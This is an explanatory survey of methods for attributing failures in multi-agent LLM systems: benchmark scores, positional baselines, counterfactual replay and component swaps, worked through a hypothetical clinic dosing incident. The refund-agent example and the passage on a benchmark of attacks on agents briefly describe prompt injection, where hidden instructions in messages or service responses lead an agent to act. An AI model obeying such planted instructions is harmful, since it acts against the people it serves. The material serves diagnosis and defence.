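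General-purpose models have since overtaken those scores. Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested five commercial models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). GPT-5.6 Terra did best on the automatic runs, with 52.4 per cent, and Opus 4.8 did best on the hand-built ones, with 39.3 per cent. *BLADE*, using a different model, reached 54.0 per cent on the automatic runs by checking how each agent used the information it received. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 automatic and 28 hand-built runs. With sets that small, one hand-built run changes the score by 3.6 points, so small differences between models mean little.

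Models name the right agent more often than the right step. In the hand-built runs, Opus 5 named the right agent 82.1 per cent of the time but the right step only 35.7 per cent. The small model Gemma 4B named the right agent in 60.7 per cent of those runs and the right step in only 7.1 per cent. Much of the agent score must therefore come from guesses that happen to land on the right agent, which is easy when one agent speaks often. This makes high agent scores less encouraging for anyone who cares mainly about components.

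In 2026 Jiale Liu and colleagues followed with *Who&When Pro*, which replaces human labels with planted errors. They replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, injected a failure at a chosen step and let the run continue. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks, each with a known failing step. The best score comes from *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which a model trained on part of the text-only runs found the planted step in 91.4 per cent of 1,251 others. GPT-5.6 Luna, without that training, found it in 63.6 per cent when it read step by step and 33.3 per cent when it read the whole trace at once.

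The 91.4 per cent probably overstates what such a reader would achieve on a real incident. On Who&When's naturally occurring failures, the same method, trained on a different dataset, found the failing step in 45.4 per cent of the automatic runs and 33.3 per cent of the hand-built ones. Planted errors also seem easier to spot. When *BLADE*'s audit flagged an agent for misusing its information, the flagged step was the labelled one in 59.5 per cent of cases in one planted set, but in only 11.9 per cent in Who&When. Guo and colleagues also found that the logs in the planted set revealed the answers. In 636 of 811 runs, one log entry failed to match the message it described, and that message was the planted error. They removed the fields that revealed this before testing, but a model trained with them left in could score well without learning to diagnose anything.

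The results do not favour one reading procedure either. Guo and colleagues ran all three with the same model on five sets of runs. All-at-once reading did best on three sets, binary search on two, and step-by-step reading on none. But with GPT-5.6 Luna, step-by-step reading scored nearly twice as high as all-at-once reading. An investigator who plans to rely on a model's reading should first test the procedures on similar traces where the failing step is known.

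### The last-step shortcut

A high score may also reflect where the labels fall. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied silent failures, in which an agent leaves its task undone but reports no error. Their agents handled airline and retail customers in τ-bench, a simulation that judges success by the final state of a database. Naagarajan and Streif could therefore use replay to look for the point of no return. They worked out the database state that the correct actions would produce, then found the agent's earliest change after which those actions could no longer produce it.

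In most of the failures, no step ruled out success. Typically, the agent looked up a customer's details and transferred the customer to a human without making the requested change, although it still could have made it. For these omissions, Naagarajan and Streif labelled the step at which the agent gave up, which is by definition at or near the end of the run. A rule that always named the last step, without reading the trace, scored as follows.

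| Runs | Failed runs | Last step is the labelled one |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, smaller Llama model | 110 | 96% |
| Airline, smaller Llama model | 34 | 88% |
| Airline, larger Llama model | 39 | 67% |

No method they tested on these runs did as well as the last-step rule. A reader based on the agent's internal activity found 12 per cent of the labelled steps in the retail runs. GPT-4o also did worse than the rule, because it tended to pick an early cause. Mistral-Small-24B scored 41 per cent on the smaller Llama's airline runs and 5 per cent on the larger one's. Once the researchers told it that the right answer for an omission was the step where the agent gave up, its scores rose to 85 and 31 per cent. Much of the apparent failure to read the trace therefore came from applying a different labelling rule.

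In a larger set of runs, Naagarajan and Streif found that replay could verify a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1 per cent). The proportion was 36.4 per cent for airline tasks and 2.3 per cent for retail. When they scored only failures with a verified step, the labels moved towards the middle of the run and the accuracy of the position rules fell close to chance. The proportion varies widely elsewhere, from none of one model's airline failures to 87.4 per cent of GPT-4.1's failures on a set of telecom tasks. An investigator therefore can't assume that an incident has a point of no return before the end, or that it lacks one.

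Their proposed correction, positional lift, needs only the labels and the length of each run:

1. Score three rules that always name the first, middle or last step, along with a random guess, which is right with probability 1/*n* in a run of *n* steps.
2. Split the runs at random into two halves. Use one half to find which position rule does best, then score that rule on the rest. Average the score over many such splits.
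3. Subtract that score from the accuracy of the method under test. Report the difference, the lift, with an interval that shows its uncertainty and a test against the same position rule.
4. If several methods or datasets are involved, adjust for the number of comparisons, and credit a method only if its lift is still positive.

On Who&When's automatic runs, always naming the first step is right 16 per cent of the time. The best published score that Naagarajan and Streif cite is 52 per cent, which is 36 points higher. On the hand-built runs, always naming the last step is right 12 per cent of the time, which beats the 8.8 per cent from the original experiments. The 2026 results are well above both baselines, so the last-step shortcut cannot explain most of the progress on the benchmark.

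Naagarajan and Streif applied the correction to 30 pairings of a method with a baseline. Six survived, and in all six the method was a model looking for the first wrong step in mathematical solutions. None of the methods they ran on agent traces survived, although several published systems do beat the position rules. Some of this may reflect small samples, since the agent datasets in their main comparison have between 27 and 126 runs. And when the last-step rule is right 96 per cent of the time, even a perfect method can gain only four percentage points. Such a dataset can't be used to tell good methods from bad ones, and Naagarajan and Streif accept that results on it don't show that the methods lack skill.

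The same correction applies when an investigator has to decide whether a run failed at all, as they may when searching a year of logs for similar incidents. Naagarajan and Streif measured how often each method gave a failed run a higher suspicion score than a successful one, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Counting the steps scored about 72 per cent, because failed runs tended to be longer. Their detector, which compares the agent's internal activity with that of successful runs, scored 79 per cent. Mistral-Small-24B, given the transcripts, classified 99 per cent of the runs as failures and ranked them no better than chance. Where failures are rare, most of the detector's alerts would also be false. If 1 per cent of runs fail and it flags a tenth of the successful ones, only about 6 per cent of its alerts are real failures. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using it to decide which runs people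 should review first.

In a product that ends with a filter or a human reviewer, blame under the last-step rule always falls on that last safeguard, which makes it a liability sink. If the reviewer was nearly always blamed in past findings, a vendor's report that its diagnostic tool agreed with those findings 90 per cent of the time would mean little.

### More than one valid answer

In and colleagues argue that searching for a single failing step is a mistake. Their three experts independently labelled 289 failed runs and disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60 per cent of cases. Some disagreements came from different ideas of a good strategy. One expert might expect the agents to search the web first and mark starting with code as an error, while another would accept it. In and colleagues rank the steps by the share of experts who marked them, rather than settling such disputes.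 A step that all three marked comes first, and one that a single expert marked stays on the list with that expert's reason.

Other datasets support this. Naagarajan and Streif report that 81.1 per cent of the 143 annotated traces in TRAIL contain more than one marked error, with an average of four. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of unsafe agent runs, gives each run one main label for how it failed, and its human annotators agreed on that label only 67.3 per cent of the time. Its developers acknowledge that one label may leave out other valid readings when a failure has several causes. In the clinic's first incident, for example, the NESS test counts R, M and G all as causes.

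In and colleagues go further and attribute language models' poor scores largely to benchmarks that accept only one answer. When they sampled several answers from a model, the answers covered many of the experts' different views. This is good evidence that the old scores were too harsh, but the task is also easier when a model can give several answers and needs to match only one of several experts. *Who&When Pro* is a useful check because its errors are planted, which leaves much less room for disagreement. GPT-5.6 Luna still missed more than a third of the planted steps with its better procedure, so ambiguous labels explain some of the errors but probably not all.

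The parties to a dispute could also easily mistake the ranking's percentages for causal shares. If two of three experts mark M, the 67 per cent measures agreement among the experts, not how much of the harm M caused.

### Information that the answers leave out

A model's internal activity may also contain more information about the failing step than its answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity at the end of a step to score how likely that step is to be the failing one. They used seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and compared the probes with the best of three ways of asking the model directly. The probes found the right step more often for every model on both parts of Who&When. For the largest model, Qwen 7B, accuracy on the automatic runs was 47.6 per cent with the probe and 14.3 per cent with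 direct questioning.

The paper then introduces grafting, a method for getting that information into the answer. It identifies the parts of the model whose attention most often falls on the failing step, and the parts that most affect which step number the model writes. During a new run, it uses the first group to choose a step by vote and pushes the second group towards that step's number. With grafting, Qwen 7B's own answers were right 30.2 per cent of the time on the automatic runs, about double its best result from ordinary prompting.

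Zheng and colleagues call the difference a "knows-but-won't-say" gap, a name that may overstate what the probes show. The probes learned from labelled examples, so they could pick up the annotators' convention for choosing a step, while the prompted models had only a description to work from. Mistral's jump from 41 to 85 per cent after it learned the labelling rule suggests this advantage can be large. It is also unclear whether the gap persists in frontier models. GPT-5.6 Terra's direct answers scored higher on the automatic runs than any of the small models' probes. An outside investigator normally cannot see inside a hosted model, so only the supplier could probe it.

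### What a reading can establish

Some findings require only the trace and a specification. If the trace shows that R returned a sheet listing 200 mg when the current sheet listed 100 mg, R supplied outdated information. If M's instructions required it to halve the dose and its draft repeats the sheet's figure, M did not follow them. These findings may establish which component fell short of a standard.

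The shortfall did not necessarily cause the harm. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a label based on a finished transcript does not show whether the labelled behaviour caused the failure or merely accompanied it. They cite an earlier study of multi-agent failures that found poor verification was also common in successful runs. An investigator who reads only failed runs will see the missing check each time and may conclude that it caused the failures.

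Counting labels across many runs doesn't solve this, because the counts can reflect how the benchmark was built. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a collection of attacks on AI agents to find out which route delivered the harmful instructions. Responses from online services carried 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks, but the benchmark's designers had used that route in 84.6 per cent of the labelled tasks. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, Pakhomov and Nijkamp could not tell whether service responses were more or less dangerous than local files.

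Reading a trace is therefore best used to produce a list of suspects for testing. Each entry should name a component and a step, the reference behaviour, and the result the reader expects from correcting the step. A shortlist is more likely than a single answer to include the failing step. On one set of natural failures, *ReCast* ranked the labelled step first in 35.7 per cent of runs and in its top five in 78 per cent. The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, since a random guess was right about one time in eight and five guesses cover much of a short trace. Testing five steps still takes less work than testing all of them.

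Investigators should also add components that the reader of the trace had no chance to name. Jin and colleagues consider only the actions of models as candidates, so their method could not select a document store that returned an old sheet. Fuller traces help because a reader can't suspect a component whose output nobody recorded. For the clinic, the list of changes to try should include a corrected sheet for R, a halved dose for M, a working filter for G, and the corrections to R and M together.

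## Testing a suspected cause by replaying the run

A list of suspected causes contains predictions, such as "if R had supplied the current sheet, the patient would have received a safe dose". Investigators can test a prediction by restoring the run to the moment before the suspected step, correcting that step and letting the system continue.

Running the whole task again is a poor way to test a suspected cause, because too much else changes. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems, all using one model at its least random setting. When they restarted the failed tasks from the beginning, the same failure recurred only 68 per cent of the time. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of the 54 failed at least once. So when a run succeeds after a correction, the correction may not be the reason. For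 example, one task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The web pages that the agents extracted did not contain the data, but a rerun with no correction still produced the accepted answer, 30 per cent, with a note that it relied on general historical patterns.

The replay tool SymTrace restarts the system and keeps the early part of the run fixed by answering every model or tool call with its recorded result. It switches to live calls at the suspected step. The same failure recurred in 81 per cent of these replays. The gain over a full rerun was about 10 percentage points when the tool could reuse two or three steps, and 26 points when it could reuse nine or more.

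### The procedure

1. Restore the system to its state just before the suspected step. That state includes the conversation so far, the files and databases, and anything else that later steps depend on.
2. Verify the restoration. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, repeat every recorded action and check that each result matches the recording byte for byte before they change anything.
3. Change one thing, preferably to the component's reference behaviour, so that the result answers a stated comparison.
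4. Let the system continue to the end many times.
5. Run the placebo replay: return to the same point, change nothing, and continue the same number of times.
6. Subtract the harm rate after the change from the harm rate in the placebo replay, and report the uncertainty in both.

This procedure makes sense for the clinic's first incident only if we put some chance back into it. Suppose that M leaves out the kidney rule in one draft out of five, and that G consists of fixed rules that miss every unsafe dose of this kind. The investigators restore the run to the point before R's search and replay it 50 times under each condition. The intervals give the underlying rates that are reasonably consistent with the counts.

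| What the investigators change | Harmful doses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (placebo) | 50 of 50 | 93–100% |
| R supplies the current sheet | 10 of 50 | 11–33% |
| M always halves the dose | 50 of 50 | 93–100% |

Correcting the sheet lowers the rate of harm by 80 percentage points, yet in the earlier but-for analysis a correct sheet alone did not help the patient. The results differ because that analysis held M's mistake fixed, whereas in a replay M drafts again and usually applies the rule. The vendor can still truthfully say that a correct sheet would not have helped if M had made the same mistake, but the investigators can reply that M probably wouldn't have repeated it. To test the vendor's claim, they would have to correct the sheet and also force M's draft to leave out the rule. Lewis's approach favours letting M draft freely, since it fixes only what happened before the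 change, but an expert's report should state which version the expert ran.

The placebo replay matters most when systems often recover by themselves. In an experiment from *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), simply retrying from a checkpoint rescued 16 per cent of the flagged runs, while telling the agent which check had failed rescued 45 per cent. The message therefore accounts for only the difference, 29 percentage points.

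Investigators should compare the final outcomes of the original and altered runs, because the two soon stop matching step by step. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed the first action a web-browsing agent had chosen. Over the next three steps, the agent chose the same action in both runs only about a quarter of the time. After one step, the two runs were already on largely different web pages.

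### Redrawing a step and everything after it

Investigators can change a step in several ways. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, sets out five.

| Intervention | What the investigator does | Example from the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw | Ask the model to decide again from the same input | M drafts again from the outdated sheet |
| Action | Force a particular decision | M's draft halves the dose |
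| Observation | Replace the result of a tool | R returns the current sheet |
| Context | Edit the earlier history | The system prompt now includes the kidney rule |
| Policy | Swap the model from that step onwards | The previous version of M drafts the dose |

Shah uses redrawing to search for the decisive step because it doesn't require a theory of what the correct action would have been. The method keeps every step before step *k* unchanged, redraws step *k*, lets the agent continue many times, and records how often the bad outcome recurs. It then moves to the next step.

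Redrawing an early step also redraws every later one, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of a single step. In Shah's example, a support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Suppose the agent would refuse three times in ten if it made the decision again. Redrawing the decision would then prevent the refund 30 per cent of the time. Redrawing the harmless lookup would prevent it equally often, because the agent would have to make the decision again afterwards. The two steps therefore look equally important when judged by the size of the effect.

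Shah chooses the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, and calls it the *point of commitment*. In the refund example, that step is the decision, since the agent carries out the refund mechanically once it has decided. The rule identified the middle step in a simulated three-step run where Shah had made that step decisive.

Shah validated the method only on simulations of this kind, and the rule has two weaknesses for investigators. One is that its result depends on the number of replays. If a late step would rescue one run in fifty, 20 replays would include no rescue about two times in three, whereas 500 would almost certainly include at least one. The extra replays would move the point of commitment to a later step, even though the system had not changed.

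A more serious weakness is that redrawing detects only failures that might have gone differently by chance. The clinic's filter applies fixed rules, so rerunning it on the same dose gives the same answer, and its measured effect is zero. A model that always fails to apply the kidney rule would also go undetected. To detect these failures, the investigator has to force the correct action, which requires a specification or some other reference behaviour. Effects from separate steps can also overlap, so Shah uses Shapley values to divide the effect among the steps.

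### What one corrected action can repair

*ReplayRCA*, from October 2026, applies the full procedure to other models' diagnoses. It uses a simulated back office for an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records. Canale and Soulis gave 13 models the complete record of each of 62 failed runs and told them only that the run had failed. For each run, a model had to choose one step and one replacement action. Canale and Soulis then restored the run, carried out the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. In the placebo replays, they used the agent's own action instead of the replacement.

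The test discarded or shortened free text, so the models could not use the replacement to pass advice to the agent. The score therefore measured the effect of one changed action. Grok 4.7 did best, raising the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, with an interval of 40 to 63. None of the 78 pairwise differences between the 13 models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model in any continuation, and Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes.

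As a baseline, Canale and Soulis also restarted each run from a random step with the agent's original action. These runs succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time, although nothing had been corrected. The rate is striking because they had selected only failures where the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and succeeded in no more than one of five restarts from just before its first irreversible action. Without this baseline, an investigator could pick steps at random and appear to have repaired more than a quarter of the failures.

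Always blaming the last step also works badly under this test. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol correct the final step of every run, its effect fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

In one case, a customer was owed compensation for several late deliveries. The agent issued the refunds, sent an email at step 43 and declared the task complete at step 44. The run failed only because the email was missing or incomplete, so the refunds must have been right. The models proposed different corrections.

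| Step | Replacement | Success after the change | Success in the placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up another order (Claude Fable 5.1) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | Refund €12.26 on one order instead of €2.66 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 43 | Send a corrected email (Grok 4.7 and six others) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Most of the uncertainty at step 43 comes from the placebo, which was run only five times. It succeeded once, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 4 to 62 per cent. Two more models rewrote the email, and each version succeeded in four of five continuations, bringing the total for the nine corrected emails to 43 of 45, or 96 per cent. Even 62 per cent is far below that, so the effect is real, though its size is uncertain.

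With the change at step 42, successes fell from three in five runs to none in five. These counts alone could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.17). But the original refund was correct and the agent could not take back a wrong one, so the larger refund made failure certain. With five runs on each side, investigators often need this kind of knowledge of the system to interpret the result.

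Judging by the two placebos, sending the faulty email in the original run also seems to have cut the chance of success from about 60 to about 20 per cent. In the placebo at step 42, the agent repeated its correct refund, then wrote the email from scratch, and succeeded three times in five. In the placebo at step 43, it had already sent the faulty email, and it recovered only once in five.

### A successful repair may not identify a fault

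Canale and Soulis warn that a step is not necessarily the root cause of a failure just because correcting it fixes the run. In their example, an agent skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. The run could be fixed either by making the agent read the policy at step 5 or by entering the right amount at step 40.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in multi-agent systems, where several corrections could each repair the same failure. The method splits a long run into attempts, each with its own plan. For each attempt, a language model proposes a cause of the failure and a way to correct either the plan or an instruction from the coordinating agent. The system then continues from the corrected point. These corrections turned 18 per cent of failures into successes on one set of tasks and 28 per cent on another. The tests confirmed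 or refuted between 30 and 60 per cent of the proposed causes. A repeated failure refutes a proposed cause only if the agents carried out the correction, which helps explain why so many tests were inconclusive.

In a dispute over responsibility, replaying the run with the wrong replacement output could put unfair blame on the model supplier. Suppose investigators replay the clinic's run with M's draft changed from 200 mg to 50 mg. The patient is safe, and a lawyer might conclude that M was at fault for drafting 200 mg. But M was given the outdated sheet, so it would have drafted 100 mg even if it had applied the kidney rule. The replay shows that a different output from M could have prevented the harm, which is true of almost any component late in the chain. To test M's own failure, the investigators must change the draft to 100 mg, as M's specification requires.

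*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses an even looser test for possible causes. It generates three replacements for a step and counts the step as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. It reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7 per cent. However, it actually re-executed runs only for the programming tasks. On the other three sets of tasks, a language model predicted what would have happened after the change. Canale and Soulis also found no paired placebo in this method or in several similar ones.

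Taking the best of three attempts makes the missing placebo a more serious problem. If runs recovered on their own 27.7 per cent of the time, as in *ReplayRCA*'s random restarts, three independent attempts would include at least one success 62 per cent of the time. That figure can't be applied directly to *CausalFlow*, because its tasks differ and its programming tests are deterministic, but the same effect is a reason for investigators to compare average recovery rates instead of looking for one successful run.

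### The chance of success, step by step

Investigators can also restart the run from many points without correcting anything, and measure how its chance of success changes. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for AI agents that repair software. Let V(*t*) be the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from just after step *t*. V(0) is its chance at the start, and on a failed run the value after the last step is zero. The loss at step *t* and that step's share of the failure are

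loss(*t*) = V(*t* − 1) − V(*t*)

share(*t*) = loss(*t*) / V(0).

If the chance of success starts at 60 per cent, a step that lowers it from 45 to 15 per cent has a share of 30/60, or half. A step that improves the chance has a negative share. On a failed run, the losses add up to the starting chance, V(0), so the shares add up to one.

This gives a causal share by an explicit rule that is easy to apply to the clinic. Suppose R returns an outdated sheet in 10 per cent of searches, M leaves out the kidney rule in 20 per cent of drafts, and these failures are independent. The table shows the first incident with two filters, one that misses 10 per cent of unsafe doses and one that misses them all.

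| Point in the run | Chance of a safe dose, good filter | Share of the step | Chance of a safe dose, useless filter | Share of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 97.2% | | 72% | |
| R has supplied the outdated sheet | 90% | 7.4% | 0% | 100% |
| M has left out the kidney rule | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| G has let the dose through | 0% | 92.6% | 0% | 0% |

The rule assigns 92.6 per cent of the responsibility to a usually reliable filter for its rare miss, but none to a filter that never works. It compares each step with how the same system usually behaves at that point. A useless filter behaves as usual when it misses a dose, so its failure lowers the chance of success from the start rather than at its own step. M's share is zero with either filter because R had already made the draft unsafe. If M had acted before R, M would have received R's share and R none.

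An agent's usual behaviour is a sensible reference for an operator deciding when to restart it if it is struggling. Shen and colleagues' agent succeeded in 39 per cent of 240 real restarts from points chosen using their curves, compared with an estimated 26 per cent if it had continued. The same reference would create a perverse incentive if it were used to divide responsibility for an injury among companies, because a supplier could escape its share if its component failed consistently.

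Measuring the curve takes a lot of computation. Shen and colleagues first gave an agent eight attempts at each of 150 programming tasks. They studied failures only on the 21 tasks it solved between two and six times, since an agent that always or almost always fails has little or no chance of success to lose. For each failed run, they restarted the agent eight times from points spaced five or ten steps apart. They then searched between those points wherever the chance of success fell sharply, and took up to 32 samples on each side of the largest drop. They completed curves for 47 runs, and the average run took 331 continuations.

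In 17 of the 47 runs, a single drop in the chance of success accounted for at least half of the total loss. In the other 30, the chance fell gradually over many steps. The largest drop usually came early, at a median of just over a quarter of the way through the run, and in 35 runs the agent had not edited any code before that step. Typically, it had read something and drawn the wrong conclusion. Shen and colleagues also estimated a point of no return for every run, after which they were 95 per cent confident that the chance of success was below 15 per cent. This point came a median of six steps after the largest drop.

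They then asked four OpenAI models to read each run and mark the first mistake. Only 7 of the 188 answers matched the step with the largest drop in the measured chance of success. In 26 answers, the model found no mistake, and 66 per cent of the other 162 named a step where that chance did not fall. A second, weaker agent gave similar results, with 14 matches in 240 answers.

The match rate overstates how badly the judges did, because the full sampling procedure itself found the exact step only 28 per cent of the time in simulations based on the measured curves. Small losses at the marked steps could also have gone undetected, since with 16 continuations on each side the measured difference has a standard error of up to 18 points. But only 4 of the 95 different steps that Shen and colleagues tested this way showed a drop of 20 points or more, so the judges were rarely close to a large loss.

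The judges were also looking for mistakes, whereas the curve tracks the agent's chance of success. If an agent makes the same mistake on nearly every attempt, a judge may correctly mark it even though the curve barely moves. The curve may also barely move after an obvious error if the agent can easily recover from it. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that the judge was wrong about the mistake, but a judge's label shouldn't be used as a measure of how much the mistake reduced the chance of success.

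### When the replay differs from the original run

All of these results depend on restoring the original system, and for a hosted model the provider controls whether that is possible. *CausalVerify* (2026) reports that 20 of 162 failed runs could not be retried because the provider had retired the model. If the provider has updated the model since the incident, the placebo replay will not correct for the change, because both sets of replays use the new version. Comparing them gives a valid result for the new model, but that result may be irrelevant to the injury. If the placebo replays hardly ever reproduce the harm, the model may have changed, although the same pattern would appear if the harm was a rare chance outcome in the original run.

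A hosted model may answer the same request differently even when the model hasn't changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a hosted model with the same random seed, a number meant to fix the model's random choices. None of the four pairs of answers they could compare matched. On a model server they controlled, all 34 calls matched exactly. The hosted sample is tiny, but Shah gives a general reason to expect such differences, which is that a shared server groups requests into batches of varying size, and this can slightly change the arithmetic. Repeated sampling handles ordinary randomness of this kind, but it can establish only how a change affects the chance of harm.

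Tools that act on the world are hard to replay. Investigators cannot give another patient an overdose to see whether the filter misses it again, and they should not send a customer 50 real emails. Shah leaves such tools out of scope and uses imitations. Recorded tool results are safe to reuse only while the new run makes the same requests as the old one. After a correction, the system may request a document that it never requested in the original run, so the investigator has to build a simulation or contact the live service. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, a request to Wikipedia that had originally worked returned an error because the system had made too many requests.

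Human replies cannot be regenerated from a recording either. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed one earlier model reply at a time in conversations that had gone badly, then repeated the user's original messages. At least one such change improved the result in 63.7 per cent of 237 selected conversations. But the user might have responded differently to the changed reply, so the effect holds only for the messages the user actually sent. The same limit would apply to a clinician who questions an odd dose in one replay but has no reason to in another.

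Replay can mislead when a restored state looks identical to the original but behaves differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task and checked the copies with digital fingerprints, which matched exactly. The simulation made tools fail at random, and a fixed program, rather than a model, chose the next actions. The restored copies diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5 per cent, and in 20 when it was 20 per cent. Yet five copies of the same state always agreed with one another.

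The saved state had left out the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, so each copy started from the beginning of the sequence, while the original run was already partway through it. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position as well, every copy matched the original. The final grade had been the same throughout, so investigators who checked only the outcome would have missed the problem. Agreement among copies is weak evidence that a replay is faithful, because all the copies can share the same omission.

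The choice of check can also change how many runs seem replayable. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. They first required the printed text, database changes and final verdict to match. 42 runs passed with the declared settings, and 68 passed when they reset the random numbers before every interaction. When they ignored the printed text, the difference between the two settings shrank from 26 runs to 4, because most of the mismatches were messages about when a login would expire.

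Some of the ignored details could still matter later. Liu and Lu added the same few commands to both reconstructions of a run, each of which had passed every check. The commands logged out and then tried to add a playlist using an earlier login. One reconstruction allowed the change and the other refused it, because the two had stored different login credentials. A replay that reproduces the original ending can therefore still give a misleading result once an intervention changes the run's course.

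Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who presents replay evidence should include a *replay certificate*, a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a separate reference run, with nothing edited in either. The reference can be the live run or a state that investigators rebuild by repeating all the recorded steps. Investigators should also plant a known difference to confirm that their check can detect one.

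The certificate needed depends on the claim. An expert who says what would have happened in this particular run, with the same random choices, needs evidence that replays match step by step. Evidence that restored and live runs produce the same outcomes at similar rates, within a margin set in advance, is enough to support a claim that a correction would have lowered the risk from 100 to 20 per cent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no such certificate in the methods they reviewed, including *DoVer* and *Causal Agent Replay*. *ReplayRCA* does verify each restoration, but in a simulated world designed to be repeatable.

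The second kind of certificate poses another difficulty for incident investigators, who have only one live run of the incident and so no live rate to compare. The clinic's investigators would have to test their replay system on other requests, running each one live and then from a restored state. If the replays produced unsafe drafts for similar patients at the same rate as the live runs, the investigators could then argue that the system is also reliable for this patient. Only the model supplier could run these tests with the exact version of M from the day of the incident, unless it had kept that version available to others.

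## Separating the model's part from the software around it

A supplier whose model drafted a dangerous dose may argue that any other model would have done the same with those instructions and that dosing sheet. To test this, investigators have to replace the model with another and run the system again. They can't test it by correcting one output in a replay. They can also test the other companies' components by replacing them.

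### Swapping one component

A clean swap changes one component and leaves the rest as it was on the day of the incident. The component being swapped determines what investigators replace it with and what can go wrong.

| Component | Replacement | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Another version, or a rival, with the same input and settings | The vendor may have tuned the prompt to the original model |
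| System prompt | The same prompt with one line removed or restored | A line may matter only in combination with others |
| Retrieved text | The right document, in the same place and format | A document of a different length changes more than the facts |
| Filter | A repaired version | A filter that blocks every reply would also prevent the harm |
| Harness | Another harness, or the same one with one function changed | Two harnesses usually differ in many ways at once |
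| Serving software (runs the model on the host's computers) | The same model on other servers | Normally only the company hosting the model can do this |

The filter is often the easiest component to test. If it acts last and its output doesn't feed back into the system, investigators can run a repaired version on recorded drafts without calling the model again.

Harnesses are the hardest components to swap cleanly. *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (Yi and Song, 2027) divides a harness into five parts: what it shows the model, which actions it offers, which it blocks, how it repairs errors and what it logs. Investigators can credit an effect to one part only if the harnesses they compare differ in that part alone. Even then, the effect includes the model's reaction. For example, one harness might run a command that fails and show the model the error,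 while a stricter one blocks the command and reports the block. The error and the block report give the model different evidence about the state of the task, so it may choose a different next step. A change to the blocking rule can therefore alter behaviour several steps later.

### What to put in the model's place

As the first incident showed, investigators learn different things by comparing M with its specification, its previous version or a rival model. They can make the last two comparisons by swapping in the other model. To compare M with its specification, they have to replace its output with the correct one, because another model may share the fault.

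Investigators could also replace the model with ordinary code. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined a test in which agents download trade records from an unreliable online service and clean them up. Kimi and Claude, two leading models, each averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results, which left the model almost nothing to decide. In a product built like this, swapping in any other model would show no effect because of the harness, so the result would be very little evidence about the model's quality.

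Tuning a product to one model complicates the choice of a rival to compare it with. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes how the company adjusts its coding product to each new model before release. A rival tested with a prompt written for another model may do worse than it would in a product built around it. Investigators could rewrite the prompt for the rival, but then they have changed two components and can't attribute the result to the model alone. Keeping the original prompt is the fairer test of what would have happened if the vendor had switched models the day before the incident, while rewriting it is better for asking what would have happened if the vendor had chosen the rival at the start.

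### The clinic's second incident

Some months later, another of the clinic's patients receives an unsafe dose. R has again returned an outdated sheet, but this time M's drafts vary a lot from run to run. The investigators restore the run to the point before R's search and replay it 200 times in each of four arms, including a placebo arm.

| What the investigators change | Unsafe replies sent out | Rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
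|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 of 200 | 45% | | |
| Correct dosing sheet | 40 of 200 | 20% | 25 points | 16 to 34 |
| Another model | 84 of 200 | 42% | 3 points | −7 to 13 |
| Repaired filter | 0 of 200 | 0% | 45 points | 38 to 52 |

If *p*₀ is the rate with nothing changed, *p*₁ the rate after the swap and *n* the number of replays in each arm, the reduction and its approximate interval are

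(*p*₀ − *p*₁) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n* + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*].

For the sheet, the square root comes to 0.045, which gives 25 points plus or minus about 9.

The investigators can say with some confidence that, with this model and filter, the outdated sheet raised the risk of an unsafe reply by 16 to 34 percentage points. But one reply in five was unsafe even with the correct sheet, so they can't say the outdated sheet caused this patient's overdose. Whether it did is a question about the probability of necessity, the chance that this harm would not have happened without the failure.

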